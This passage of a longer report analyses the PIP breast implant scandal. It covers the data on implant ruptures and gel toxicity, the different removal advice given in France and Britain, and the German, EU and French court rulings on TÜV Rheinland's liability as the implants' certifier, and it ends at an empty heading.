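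The main reason was poor data. All breast implants can rupture, so a rupture did not in itself suggest a defect, and surgeons often did not report it. One surgeon published a case in a medical journal without telling the MHRA, because he did not consider a ruptured implant a risk to health. *Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) breast implants* (Keogh, 2012), the final report of a British expert group on the medical risks, estimated that only about one rupture in six had been reported to the MHRA. French surgeons complained to Le Quotidien du Médecin about paper forms and an agency that never answered. Even good clinical care could fail to reveal the problem. The Institut Curie, a Paris cancer centre, had 815 patients with PIP implants and saw no sign before 2009 that they were defective.

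Only PIP received incident reports from every country. Each regulator saw the reports from its own country and had to ask PIP for the rest. The MHRA also feared that acting on surgeons' impressions could cause an unwarranted scare and expose it to a challenge from PIP.

These are good excuses for not suspecting the gel, but weaker ones for the slow response to the ruptures. The MHRA wrote to PIP more than 20 times between 2003 and 2010, often because the company had answered late or contradicted itself. It also missed a chance to investigate in February 2007, when a practice nurse for the third surgeon asked what to do with three more ruptured implants. The MHRA encouraged her to report them but said that it could not test them or pay for independent tests. Testing the gel might have exposed the fraud three years earlier, though testing only the shell would have missed it. This happened in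 November 2007, when an affected patient sent the MHRA an independent report that blamed material fatigue in the shell.

### How often the implants ruptured

Nobody knows exactly how many women received PIP's gel implants. Building Better Healthcare's *PIP breast implants no threat to health, new report finds* gives about 300,000 in 65 countries, but other estimates are 400,000 or more. About 40,000 were in the UK, more than in France. In March 2012 AFSSAPS told other regulators that it could not vouch for the gel in implants made before 2001 either, which added as many as 7,000 British women to the MHRA's original estimate.

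The best evidence on ruptures comes from Keogh's group. At its request, the MHRA asked all the major British providers in February 2012 for their records from 2001 to 2011. The replies covered about 240,000 implants of all brands in 130,000 women and included detailed findings from 5,600 removal operations. An implant counted as a failure if the surgeon confirmed a rupture or significant leak on removing it, or if the woman already had a local reaction to leaking silicone. PIP's implants failed two to six times as often as other brands, and the difference was already apparent after five years.

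Publicity could have produced some of this excess, because women with PIP implants had more reason to have them checked after March 2010. The group therefore repeated the analysis without data from 2010 onwards, and the excess remained. Among private patients who had had breast enlargements, it was about fivefold. This is strong evidence that the implants were worse.

The absolute rates are much less certain, because clinics lose touch with patients and many ruptures cause no symptoms. When researchers scanned women with implants made by Mentor, an American manufacturer, 14% had a rupture by eight years. Spontaneous reports in the same study gave a rate of only 1.1% at six years. Keogh's group thought its own figures might be too low by a factor of five to ten.

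It also reanalysed a study by two surgeons, Berry and Stanek, who had tried to recall 457 patients with PIP implants from 2000 to 2005. They could not contact 37%, and another 9% declined. Of the women they examined, 35% had at least one rupture. The ten-year rupture rate would be 18% if all the missing women had intact implants, and 31% if they had ruptures at the same rate as the women examined.

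The European Commission's Scientific Committee on Emerging and Newly Identified Health Risks (SCENIHR) made a similar estimate in its second opinion. NHFT Libraries' *PIP implant breast cancer link ruled out* (2013) summarises the draft of that opinion. SCENIHR's successor, SCHEER, later calculated a rate of about 23% from newer studies and saw no need to update the opinion.

| Source | What it measured | PIP | Other brands |
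|---|---|---|---|
| Keogh | Failures in clinic records, at ten years | 3.1% | 0.5–1.1% |
| Keogh | Estimated true failures, at ten years | 15–30% | 10% at ten years (Allergan), 14% at eight (Mentor) |
| SCENIHR | Ruptures at ten years | 25–30% | 2–15% |
| SCHEER | Ruptures, newer data | About 23% | No figure |

The first row gives the fairest comparison because the same clinics recorded both groups in the same way. The estimates in the second row come from different studies with different follow-up, which is why the gap between the brands looks smaller there.

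SCENIHR and SCHEER linked the ruptures to poor shells. AFSSAPS found signs of weakness in the shells, but in Australian tests they met the standard "by a fair margin". If the two committees are right, rupture, the best-established harm to patients, may have had little to do with the industrial gel. A certifier could therefore have caught the gel fraud and still left women with implants that broke too often.

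### Toxicity and cancer

Many women feared that the gel was poisonous or caused cancer. Tests have not shown either, but the first results took months. AFSSAPS had expected them within weeks of the recall, but French courts had impounded the stocks of implants. The MHRA ordered its own tests in July 2010 and announced on 3 September that the gel showed no chemical toxicity or genotoxicity (damage to genes, which can lead to cancer). The French results on genotoxicity were negative or unclear, depending on the test and the batch.

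The main disagreement was about whether the gel caused irritation. All the PIP gels that AFSSAPS tested irritated rabbits' skin. The TGA then had the test repeated at the same French laboratory and at one in Australia, and every batch passed. According to ANSM, French doctors had reported 1,710 inflammatory reactions by early 2012, 72% of them without a rupture. Gel seeping through intact shells might explain the reactions without a rupture, but the reports have no comparison group and were made while French surgeons were looking for problems with PIP implants. In the British records, local reactions and swollen lymph nodes were three to five times as common with PIP implants as with others, though the recorded rate was only about 2% after ten years. Keogh found no evidence of a significantly higher risk of clinical problems unless the implant had ruptured.

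Chemists did find one clear difference in PIP's gel, which contained more siloxanes. These small ring-shaped silicone molecules, known as D4, D5 and D6, are also found in deodorants and hair products. Keogh's group concluded that they posed no significant risk even if an implant ruptured completely. Mothers worried about breastfeeding, and a British laboratory tested milk from one woman with a ruptured implant. It contained considerably less silicon than ordinary cow's milk, according to *Poly Implant Prosthese PIP implants toxicology testing*. This is weak evidence, because the laboratory tested a single sample with a method it had not fully validated, but it is mildly reassuring.

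In its first opinion, *The Safety of PIP Silicone Breast Implants* (2012), SCENIHR had too little evidence to say that women with PIP implants faced a greater risk than women with other implants, but it could not rule out effects on health. Its *Safety of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) Silicone Breast Implants (2013 update)* (2014) reported that nobody had linked gel from a ruptured PIP implant to a higher health risk than gel from another brand.

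The evidence is thinnest on general symptoms such as fatigue, widespread pain and breathing problems. Keogh's group decided not to study these in women with PIP implants because they are common in the general population and careful studies of other silicone implants had found no convincing link. That was a reasonable use of resources, but it means the evidence against such a link comes mostly from other brands.

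### Why France advised removal and Britain did not

On 25 November 2011 AFSSAPS received a report that a woman with PIP implants had died of anaplastic large-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that may be slightly more common in women with breast implants of any kind. The national cancer institute, consulted by the French health ministry, advised on 23 December that there was no evidence of an extra cancer risk and no reason for urgent removal, although it noted the risk of early rupture and the uncertainty about irritation. It recommended examinations every six months. But the same day the ministry recommended that all women with PIP implants, even those without symptoms, have them removed as a non-urgent precaution.

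DGS/AFSSAPS gave four grounds for removal: the gel was non-compliant, the gel and shells had quality defects, the gel varied between batches, and it was an irritant. The variation mattered most to the argument about toxicity, because finding one batch safe did not show that the others were. British chemists later disputed the variation as well. They compared five batches of PIP's gel with six from other manufacturers and found little variation except in the siloxanes.

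The MHRA announced on 23 December that it did not recommend routine removal. It had seen no evidence of extra cancers, or of unusually high rupture rates outside France. Regulators from ten other EU countries had agreed with it on a call two days earlier. Removing an implant requires surgery, which carries a small risk of death, and repeat breast enlargements have more complications than first ones.

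Six months later, Keogh's group showed that the MHRA had been wrong about the ruptures. The group still did not recommend routine removal, because ruptures without symptoms rarely came with serious problems. Among British women who had their implants removed purely as a precaution, surgeons found a rupture or severe leak in 23%, but a failure with clinical signs in only 2.2%. French surgeons found much the same, with intact implants and no symptoms in 80% of preventive removals.

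In practice the two policies were closer than the headlines suggested. Britain planned to offer women yearly checks, and removal at the first sign of rupture. A woman with intact implants could also have them removed if she and her doctor agreed. The National Health Service would pay for the removal if her clinic would not help, but would not normally pay for new implants. France treated an unapproved material as a reason for removal unless someone could show it was safe, while Britain wanted evidence that leaving it in was worse than operating.

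Swedish regulators also recommended precautionary removal, according to RAPS's *European Commission Committee Clears PIP Breast Implants*. In 2014 SCENIHR took a position closer to Britain's. It advised removal after a rupture but found no convincing data to justify routinely removing intact implants, and left that decision to each woman and her doctor.

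## What EU and German courts said a notified body must do

Women who had their PIP implants removed wanted somebody to pay for the operation, but PIP was insolvent. In several European countries they sued PIP's insurer, their surgeons, the clinics and public health agencies, according to *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* by the legal scholars Verbruggen and van Leeuwen. In Germany and France they also sued TÜV Rheinland, which was still solvent.

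### An insurance policy that covered only France

PIP had liability insurance with Allianz IARD, but the policy covered only harm in mainland France and its overseas territories. A German patient, called RB in the court papers, had received her implants in Germany and sued Allianz, TÜV Rheinland and her doctor. The higher regional court in Frankfurt asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the territorial limit violated the EU treaty's ban on discrimination by nationality. The policy did not mention nationality, but most of PIP's patients outside France were presumably not French.

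Advocate General Michal Bobek advised the court before it ruled (*Opinion of Advocate General Bobek*, 2020). He reasoned that the EU had not harmonised insurance for medical devices, so each member state could regulate the cover for devices used on its own territory, including imported ones (Agence Europe, *Regulation of insurance policies applicable to medical devices falls within national jurisdiction*). On 11 June 2020 the court held that the clause was not indirect discrimination (Neumann, *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*).

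The decision was hard on patients but fair to the insurer. Mondaq's *Medical devices and compulsory insurance in the EU*, a commentary from before the ruling, points out that insurers had negotiated such contracts on the understanding that they covered a limited territory. Still, it is odd that PIP could sell its implants in every member state but had insurance for only one. The Medical Device Regulation has not clearly closed this gap, since on the same commentary's interpretation it does not make insurance compulsory.

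### What a patient had to prove

PIP and TÜV Rheinland signed their certification contract in 1997 and chose German law to govern it. Patients were not parties to it. PIP could sue TÜV Rheinland for doing the job badly, but it was unlikely to sue over a failure to catch its own fraud. A patient had to show that TÜV Rheinland owed a duty to her and not just to PIP, that it had culpably breached that duty, and that the breach had caused her harm.

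German law offered a patient three ways to establish that TÜV Rheinland owed her a duty. She could argue that PIP's contract with TÜV Rheinland also protected her, although she had not signed it. She could use section 823(2) of the Civil Code, which makes someone liable for breaking a law meant to protect people like her. Or she could use section 823(1), the general rule on injuries to body and health. Because TÜV Rheinland had not injured anyone directly, she would then have to show that it had a special responsibility to prevent the injury.

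Courts are wary of such claims because they can make a business liable to an unpredictable number of strangers. TÜV Rheinland sold its services to one manufacturer, whose implants went into hundreds of thousands of women.

Causation was another problem for the claimants. Some of PIP's implants contained the approved gel, so each woman needed evidence about her own implants. She also had to show that a proper audit would have exposed PIP before her operation.

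### Elisabeth Schmitt's claim

Elisabeth Schmitt, a pensioner from Ludwigshafen, received PIP implants at a private German clinic in December 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 and asked the courts to hold it liable for any future losses that her health insurance would not cover.

Schmitt argued that TÜV Rheinland had announced all its visits and had never physically inspected an implant or examined PIP's business records. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Der Gerichtshof verkündet sein Urteil in Sachen Brustimplantate* (2017), she said delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP forged invoices to make it look as if it had bought the expected amount of medical gel. If so, reading them would not have helped.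 But French investigators found no falsified entries for NuSil's gel, which supports Schmitt's argument.

The regional court in Frankenthal dismissed her claim in March 2013. It held that a risk of rupture alone was not harm, that she had not shown her implants contained industrial silicone, and that TÜV Rheinland had no duty to make unannounced visits or inspect implants. The point about the silicone was fair, since she could have had the implants tested after they were removed.

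The appeal court in Zweibrücken went further in January 2014 and held that TÜV Rheinland owed patients no duty. In its view, certification existed to let the manufacturer sell its products, not to protect the women who received them. The court also thought TÜV Rheinland would have fulfilled any such duty, because the fraud was so elaborate. It considered announced visits sufficient, according to a notice from the Bundesgerichtshof (2018), Germany's highest civil court.

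According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, Peter Rott and Carola Glinski thought the appeal court had misread the purpose of the Medical Devices Directive. Rott and Glinski had already presented the PIP case as a lesson in European product safety in *„Ramsch-Implantate“* ("junk implants", 2014).

Schmitt appealed to the Bundesgerichtshof. On 9 April 2015 it put three questions about the directive to the Court of Justice:

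- Did the directive mean notified bodies to protect all potential patients, so that a body that culpably breached its duties could be directly liable to them?
- Did notified bodies have a general duty to test devices, or at least a duty to do so when there was cause?
- Did they have a general duty to examine the manufacturer's business records or visit unannounced, or at least a duty to do so when there was cause?

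### The Court of Justice's answer

In her opinion of 15 September 2016, Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston concluded that a notified body could be liable to patients if it failed in its duties under EU product safety law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Nach Ansicht von Generalanwältin Sharpston* (2016), she considered that a body that knew a device might be defective had to do everything necessary to find out whether its certification could stand. She drew on *Yonemoto*, an earlier case about importers. If national law could make importers liable in connection with EU safety rules, she saw no reason why it could not do the same for notified bodies.

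The German government relied on a different precedent, *Paul* (2004). There the court held that EU rules on banking supervision, though meant to protect depositors, did not entitle them to damages from a negligent supervisor. Sharpston rejected the comparison.

The court ruled on 16 February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to visit unannounced, test devices or examine business records, since the directive allowed such checks without requiring them.

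But the court limited notified bodies' discretion over these powers, holding that they had "a general obligation to act with all due diligence". They had to be alert, and if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to decide whether the certificate could stand. With unlimited discretion, a body could do nothing about such evidence, which would conflict with its duty to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate when the manufacturer no longer met the requirements.

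A notified body could therefore leave a manufacturer's invoices unread for years without breaching the directive. But if a surgeon sent it credible evidence that the implants contained the wrong gel, it would have to investigate properly. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen read the ruling as requiring the body to then use its powers fully, including surprise visits and physical tests.

The court rejected the Zweibrücken court's view of the purpose of certification. It said that the manufacturer had the main responsibility for safety, but that the directive also gave member states and notified bodies duties meant to protect the people who received the devices.

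The court nevertheless followed *Paul* on damages. The directive did not give patients a right to compensation from notified bodies. It required the bodies to have liability insurance but did not specify the insurance's purpose, so the court would not infer such a right from it. The EU's Product Liability Directive did not settle the matter either, because it makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault but leaves room for national laws that make others liable when they are at fault.

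National law therefore determined when a notified body was liable to patients, subject to two EU principles. A country may not treat claims connected with EU law worse than similar domestic ones (equivalence) or make them practically impossible to win (effectiveness).

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen criticise this part of the judgment. In *Paul*, the court had asked both whether the banking rules expressly gave depositors a right to damages and whether the rules needed such a right to work. In *Schmitt* it asked only about the text, and never considered whether certification could protect patients properly if they could not sue certifiers. Norbert Reich, another legal scholar, had argued that *Paul* did not apply, partly because the Medical Devices Directive explicitly aimed at a high level of protection for patients.

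They also find it odd that the court invoked equivalence and effectiveness, because those principles normally protect a right granted by EU law, and the court had just held that there was no such right. The criticism is sound, but the flaw made little practical difference in Germany. German law already let patients claim damages under a protective law, and the ruling on the directive's purpose removed the main obstacle to doing so. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen suspect the court knew this.

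### Why Schmitt still lost

On 22 June 2017 the Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's claim, as DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reported. Its judgment, *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), concerned how far a notified body's duties to test products extended. The court found no breach because the facts Schmitt had presented did not show that TÜV Rheinland knew, or should have known, before her operation that PIP was breaking the rules. It therefore left open whether a notified body could ever be liable to a patient.

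The dismissal is weaker evidence of good auditing than it might seem. The Bundesgerichtshof reviews the law and generally has to accept the lower court's findings of fact, and the Zweibrücken court had found no breach. It was also hard for Schmitt to supply better facts, because a patient could not easily learn what TÜV Rheinland's auditors had seen.

### The 2020 ruling on liability to patients

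A health insurer later raised the question that the judges had left open. It had paid for operations on 26 women who had received PIP implants. Germany's medical devices agency had recommended removal as a precaution in January 2012. Under German law, the women's claims for these costs passed to the insurer, which sued TÜV Rheinland for €50,287.15, or about €1,900 per woman. It also asked the court to declare that TÜV Rheinland would have to cover future costs, including those of insured women the insurer had not yet identified.

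The courts in Nuremberg dismissed the claim. The appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland could not owe these women any duty, so it did not examine how well TÜV Rheinland had done its work. On 27 February 2020 the Bundesgerichtshof overturned that decision in *Urteil VII ZR 151/18*.

The court agreed that the women could not rely on the certification contract. Extending the contract to them would have required assuming that PIP wanted it to protect them, when PIP had bought certification to get its implants onto the market. The judges were willing to assume that manufacturers usually want to avoid injuring anyone, but that did not make patient safety the purpose of the contract.

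The insurer's case also differed from those in which German courts had held experts liable to people outside a contract. Someone may commission a valuation, for example, to show to a buyer or lender, who then relies on it. Nobody had argued that the women chose their implants because of TÜV Rheinland's certificate. They did not see the company's work, and the CE mark was a legal condition of sale, not a special seal of quality.

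The court took a different view of section 823(2). A law counts as protective under this section only if protecting individuals is one of its aims and not just a side effect. The court found that the checks were also meant to protect patients, even though PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland. It relied on the Court of Justice's finding about the directive's purpose. It also pointed to the notified body's independence from its client, its continuing duty to check the manufacturer, and its power to withdraw certificates, much as a public authority could withdraw an approval.

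A claim for damages also had to fit with the rest of liability law. TÜV Rheinland could point out that patients already had claims against the manufacturer, and the court accepted that PIP's insolvency alone did not justify making someone else pay. But it saw nothing unusual in holding both a manufacturer and a checker liable. In 2006 it had held that an importer of work equipment could be liable for failing to test random samples.

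The judges then compared notified bodies with the state. If a German agency negligently approved a dangerous medicine, patients could claim against the state, at least as a last resort. If a private body with similar powers had been largely exempt from liability, patients would have had less protection because Europe had chosen private certification.

The court's last argument, citing the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, was that notified bodies would have asymmetric incentives if patients could not sue them. A body that was too strict could face a contract claim from the manufacturer, but one that was too lax would face no matching risk. The court concluded that notified bodies had to face the risk of claims from patients as well.

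This is the most persuasive part of the judgment because it does not depend on what PIP and TÜV Rheinland might have intended in 1997, and it applies to any certifier whose client wants to pass and whose mistakes hurt someone else. Its limit is that a rare lawsuit many years later may influence a certifier less than the prospect of losing a client this year.

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen had already noticed EU judges treating private certifiers more like public bodies. In *Fra.bo* (2012), a German certifier had refused to accept test results for an Italian company's copper pipe fittings. The Court of Justice held that EU rules on the free movement of goods applied to the certifier because it effectively controlled access to the German market. The legal scholar Harm Schepel feared that this approach would paralyse European standard-setting. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen accept that it could make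 private regulation lose its appeal, but they welcome the protection it gives to people whom certifiers affect.

### What happened after the case went back

The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back to the Nuremberg appeal court without finding TÜV Rheinland liable. The appeal court had to decide whether there had been a breach and whether it had caused the costs. It might also have to establish whether the implants had been sold or first used in Germany. The Bundesgerichtshof also said it could not rule out a claim under section 823(1). For limitation purposes, it treated the damage as occurring when the women received their implants, a more generous view of harm than the Frankenthal court had taken in Schmitt's case.

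The insurer alleged that irregularities in PIP's quality assurance were found as early as 1996 and lasted until 2004. It also alleged that TÜV Rheinland had failed to respond to problems found in 2001 and between 2004 and 2007. TÜV Rheinland denied these allegations. They fit the *Schmitt* test better than Schmitt's own because they concerned known warning signs, whereas she had mostly complained about checks that TÜV Rheinland never made.

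The insurer does not seem to have won. In November 2023, TÜV Rheinland announced that the last pending claim against it in Germany had failed, after a September judgment of the Darmstadt regional court became final. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions dismissing claims, by 20 regional courts and 17 higher regional courts. It does not mention the 2020 judgment or how the Nuremberg case ended. If the company's account is right, that case had ended by then without an award against the company, through dismissal, withdrawal or settlement.

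TÜV Rheinland has a very strong record in the German courts, but the company overstates what that record proves. It says that German courts at every level unanimously found that it had fulfilled its duties. The Nuremberg appeal court made no such finding in 2018 because it thought the question was irrelevant, and the Bundesgerichtshof then overturned the appeal court's decision. The company also lists the Court of Justice's ruling among the decisions in its favour, although that court never decided whether TÜV Rheinland had fulfilled its duties.

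The 2020 judgment therefore matters more for later cases than it did for PIP's patients. German courts can no longer dismiss a patient's claim against a certifier just because she was not its client. But she still has to prove that the certifier broke the rules, and under *Schmitt* the rules did not require the checks most likely to have caught PIP.

### Does the test reward a certifier for not looking?

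In a footnote, Verbruggen and van Leeuwen ask how TÜV Rheinland could have learned of the fraud, other than from public information, if a notified body had no duty to make unannounced visits. They think announced inspections alone would be very unlikely to uncover a fraud like PIP's.

Suppose a surprise visit costs a notified body €10,000 and has a one in 500 chance of exposing a fraud that would otherwise do €50 million of harm. On average, the visit prevents €100,000 of harm, ten times its cost. A body that had to pay for any harm it could have prevented at reasonable cost would make the visit. But if the body is liable only for ignoring evidence it already has, the visit saves it nothing. It might even uncover something suspicious, which the body would then have to investigate at the risk of losing the client.

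Notified bodies could not simply avoid looking for problems, because the directive required periodic audits whether or not anyone suspected one. A body that skipped them, or whose auditors missed something obvious in the documents in front of them, would be in breach. The Bundesgerichtshof asked what TÜV Rheinland should have known as well as what it did know. This test gives a notified body little reason to skip the basic audit, but also little reason to do more.

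Another answer is that certification was never meant to catch fraud. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen say this themselves, and add that certification depends largely on companies being willing to follow the rules. This is a fair defence of TÜV Rheinland, but it offers patients little reassurance, because the competent authorities would then have to catch fraud, and they took years to catch PIP's.

The 2020 judgment lets patients sue, which gives a notified body a reason to fulfil its legal duties. But the Bundesgerichtshof said that general injury law would not automatically require more care than the directive did, and it left open whether that law might ever require more. A German certifier could therefore have to pay damages for ignoring a warning, but probably not for skipping an optional visit that would have produced one.

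Under the narrow German reading of the test, then, a certifier does benefit from not looking, at least where checks are optional. EU legislators addressed this directly in the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in April 2017, two months after *Schmitt*, by making surprise visits, sample testing and comparisons of raw materials with production compulsory. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen observe that Schmitt had said TÜV Rheinland already had these duties, and add that the change could be taken as a sign that the old directive had not imposed them. The regulation still left notified bodies' liability to patients to national law.

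Judges could also have solved much of the problem by reading "due diligence" more broadly. The court's phrase left open how closely an auditor had to look at records it had already requested, and whether a missing purchase counted as evidence. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen predicted that French courts might answer differently from German ones, and they did. DW's *PIP breast implants* reports that one French appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed how little approved gel PIP was buying.

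## The French cases against PIP's managers and TÜV Rheinland

Unlike Elisabeth Schmitt in Germany, French claimants had the benefit of a criminal investigation. Investigators had gone through PIP's purchasing database and accounts and interviewed TÜV Rheinland's auditors, and the civil courts could use what they found. The French courts still took ten years to settle that TÜV Rheinland was at fault, and by then they had not settled the damages.

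### The criminal convictions

In 2013 the criminal court in Marseille convicted Jean-Claude Mas and other PIP managers of fraud and of deceiving buyers about the implants. Mas received four years in prison and a €75,000 fine, according to *Breast Implant Victims Receive Positive Judgment After 10-Year Battle*, an article by Pogust Goodhead, a claimants' law firm. On 2 May 2016 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence also found the managers guilty, and the Cour de cassation made the outcome final in 2018.

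TÜV Rheinland had filed a criminal complaint against PIP and its managers. In its statement *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company stresses that all three criminal courts treated it as a victim of the fraud. Being treated as a victim did not protect it in the civil courts, which had to decide whether careful auditors would have noticed the fraud.

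None of Mas's fine went to patients. It would have come to €2.50 each if shared among the roughly 30,000 women in France with PIP implants.

### Toulon in 2013 and the first appeal

The first French case against TÜV Rheinland began as an insurance dispute. Allianz, PIP's insurer, sued to annul its policies. Several distributors joined the case to argue that Allianz had to pay, and they brought in the German notified body and its subcontractor, TÜV Rheinland France. Women from France and abroad then joined. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) gives this history.

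By the time the commercial court in Toulon ruled on 14 November 2013, about 1,600 women and six distributors were asking for more than €50 million, according to DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013). Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of women at 1,700. The court held both TÜV companies liable and ordered them to pay each woman an advance of €3,400 while medical experts assessed her case.

Some of the court's reasons were weak. It thought that no notified body could have missed the lawsuits that British women had brought against PIP, or the many incident reports about its implants. TÜV replied that the court had repeated an unsupported claim about "hundreds" of British complaints, when the French authorities had counted about twenty, and that nobody had sent TÜV the incident reports. The Cour de cassation later treated these reasons as unnecessary to the result.

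In January 2014 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence rejected a first challenge by TÜV. *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes this ruling as upholding the Toulon judgment. The ruling probably concerned only the advances, because the court itself says that no appeal court held TÜV liable before 2021. The women received €5.8 million in total.

On 2 July 2015 the same appeal court cleared TÜV of any fault. TÜV had maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The distributors, who had claimed €28 million, also lost. In principle, the women now had to repay their advances, but people close to TÜV told Le Quotidien du Médecin that nobody had yet decided whether to ask for the money.

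### A second group of claims and a retrial

In April 2014 a clinic that had used PIP implants sued both TÜV companies, and distributors and thousands of women joined the case. The Toulon court found TÜV liable again on 20 January 2017, four weeks before the EU court's *Schmitt* ruling, and this time awarded each woman an advance of €3,000. One lawyer represented about 7,000 of the women and another about 13,000, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*, so the advances totalled about €60 million.

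TÜV's lawyer, Cécile Derycke, said the court "persists in ignoring very clear elements" in the company's favour. The appeal court had found no fault in the same audits.

On 10 October 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 ruling and sent the first case to Paris for a retrial. It made the *Schmitt* test more specific by requiring a notified body with evidence of a possible problem to check the devices or the manufacturer's records of raw material purchases, or to visit without notice.

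AP's *French Court Overturns Breast Implant Ruling* reported that the women from the first case no longer had to repay their advances. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the government said it expected the Paris court to settle TÜV's liability for good and decide the compensation, which proved optimistic.

### Two appeal courts and two dates

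The Aix appeal court ruled first, upholding the Toulon judgments of 2017 on the second group of claims on 11 February 2021. It accepted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others, whose documents did not show that their implants were the model TÜV had certified. It confirmed the advance of €3,000 for anxiety and ordered medical assessments to work out the rest.

The court's main evidence was that in 2004 PIP bought no approved gel but made as many gel implants as in the previous three years combined. The judges thought this justified a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud.

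On 20 May 2021 the Paris appeal court also found TÜV at fault, but only for the period from 1 September 2006 to 6 April 2010. It excluded several hundred of the roughly 2,500 women in the case, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Many of the others received €6,000 each, half for anxiety about their health and half for the distress of learning that PIP had defrauded them about the implants in their bodies.

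The Paris judges also noted the missing gel, but they relied on TÜV's own audit reports too. The auditors had repeatedly recorded serious faults in how PIP sterilised its products and handled complaints and incidents. They had also been unable to check a complaints database that PIP created on 6 February 2006. Yet they played down these problems and recommended keeping the certificate.

TÜV complained that the court never identified which evidence made a surprise visit necessary on 1 September 2006 in particular. That date is five months after the March 2006 audit, which was the first since PIP set up the database. The judges may have been allowing TÜV time to react to that audit.

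The Paris court also thought that TÜV Rheinland France had become too close to PIP. It had managed PIP's commercial relations with the German notified body and set that body's fee. By TÜV's account of the judgment, the court objected that two auditors had also handled the finances of the certification. The court also noted that PIP had got a 31% discount on a training course because one of the auditors attended it. TÜV answered that most of this happened after 2006 and so could not explain why nobody made a surprise visit that year. The point about timing is reasonable, but an auditor who also handles the client's bill has an obvious reason to keep the client happy.

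A third appeal court, in Versailles, ruled against more than 200 women in Sweden, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

### The Cour de cassation in May 2023

On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the findings of fault by the Aix and Paris courts but found that both had contradicted themselves about dates. It overturned the Versailles ruling.

The Aix court had held that the auditors should have noticed the missing gel in November 2004, but it had made TÜV pay for harm going back to April 2001, before PIP had started using its own gel. The Paris court had erred by choosing too late a date. It had found that PIP's purchases of approved gel were too small from 2002 and had stopped altogether in 2004, but it had not expected TÜV to make a surprise visit until September 2006.

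Together, the two judgments suggest that TÜV should have acted by the audit of 24–26 November 2004 at the latest. The Cour de cassation did not fix a date and left the remaining questions to the appeal court in Lyon. The date matters to individual women because, if the duty to investigate began in November 2004, a woman who received her implants in 2003 cannot claim that a surprise visit would have spared her the operation.

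The two corrections had very different practical effects. In the Paris case, the Cour de cassation reopened only the claim of J&D Medicals, a distributor that had won €10,000. In the Aix case, where TÜV faced more than 8,500 opponents, the court kept the finding of liability but cancelled the awards, so those claimants had to seek compensation again in Lyon.

The court also dealt with patients outside Europe. TÜV argued that the CE mark existed to let goods move around the European market, and that each foreign government had decided for itself whether to admit PIP's implants. The judges rejected this, reasoning that the mark also gave patients elsewhere confidence in the implants. Regulators in Colombia, Brazil and Mexico had issued warnings or halted sales after the French alert, so the judges found it reasonable to conclude that an earlier suspension in Europe would have stopped sales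 in those countries too.

TÜV also lost the argument over anxiety. It pointed out that only some of the implants contained the wrong gel, so some of the women would never suffer physical harm from it. It wanted each woman to prove her distress. The court held that the official advice to have regular checks, or even surgery, had left all of them facing uncertainty and a risk of early rupture. This was generous to the claimants, but requiring medical proof of anxiety from thousands of women would have taken years longer.

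### TÜV Rheinland's case

TÜV accepted the *Schmitt* test but said that the French courts had applied it backwards. In its view, it had no duty to compare gel purchases with production, and the courts had used the result of that comparison as the evidence that should have prompted TÜV to make it.

This is a good answer to the Aix court's broader reasoning that the directive required TÜV to examine PIP's material accounts because breast implants were already under suspicion. Such a duty is hard to reconcile with *Schmitt*, which held that notified bodies had no general duty to examine business records.

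But the Cour de cassation relied on the narrower point that TÜV's auditors had already looked at the purchase orders, which for 2004 included none for the approved gel. TÜV's argument is stronger for 2002 and 2003, when PIP was still buying some approved gel and only a full material balance would have revealed the shortfall.

The narrower reasoning does have an awkward consequence. If the auditors had never opened the purchasing records, they would have been harder to blame.

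TÜV also argued that a surprise visit is not a police search, and that an auditor investigating sterilisation faults would have checked the sterilisation and had no particular reason to inspect the silicone. The Paris judges had answered that PIP would have had no time to hide the drums, and that it took no special care to hide its orders for industrial gel when no audit was under way. Their answer shows that an auditor could have found the gel, but not that one investigating sterilisation would have looked for it. TÜV's objection is therefore strong against most of the Paris court's warning signs. It does not help TÜV with the missing purchases, which would have sent an auditor straight to the raw materials.

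TÜV said that PIP had corrected every fault recorded in the audit reports and that there was nothing left to investigate. The Paris judges gave more weight to how many faults there were and how often they recurred. Their view is more sensible for a quality system, since a company whose faults keep recurring has probably not fixed the cause.

TÜV correctly argued that the directive did not require yearly audits. It also said in its defence that it had audited PIP thirteen times, once every 11.5 months on average. The French regulator lists only twelve audits from July 1997 to January 2010, an average of nearly 14 months apart. TÜV made no audit in 2005, the year after PIP stopped buying the approved gel.

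TÜV Rheinland France argued separately that only the German notified body could order extra checks or decide whether to keep the certificate. The courts held it liable anyway, because its staff had signed all but one of the final audit reports and had understated the problems in them. This seems right, because the people deciding in Germany depended on what the auditors in France told them.

The courts disagreed mainly about which facts counted as evidence of a problem, and less about what had happened. The Aix judges who cleared TÜV in 2015 ruled before *Schmitt*, while those who found it at fault in 2021 had both *Schmitt* and the 2018 ruling to follow. German courts also applied *Schmitt*, but Ms Schmitt had to supply the facts herself, and she does not seem to have had the French investigators' figures for 2004.

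### The position since 2023

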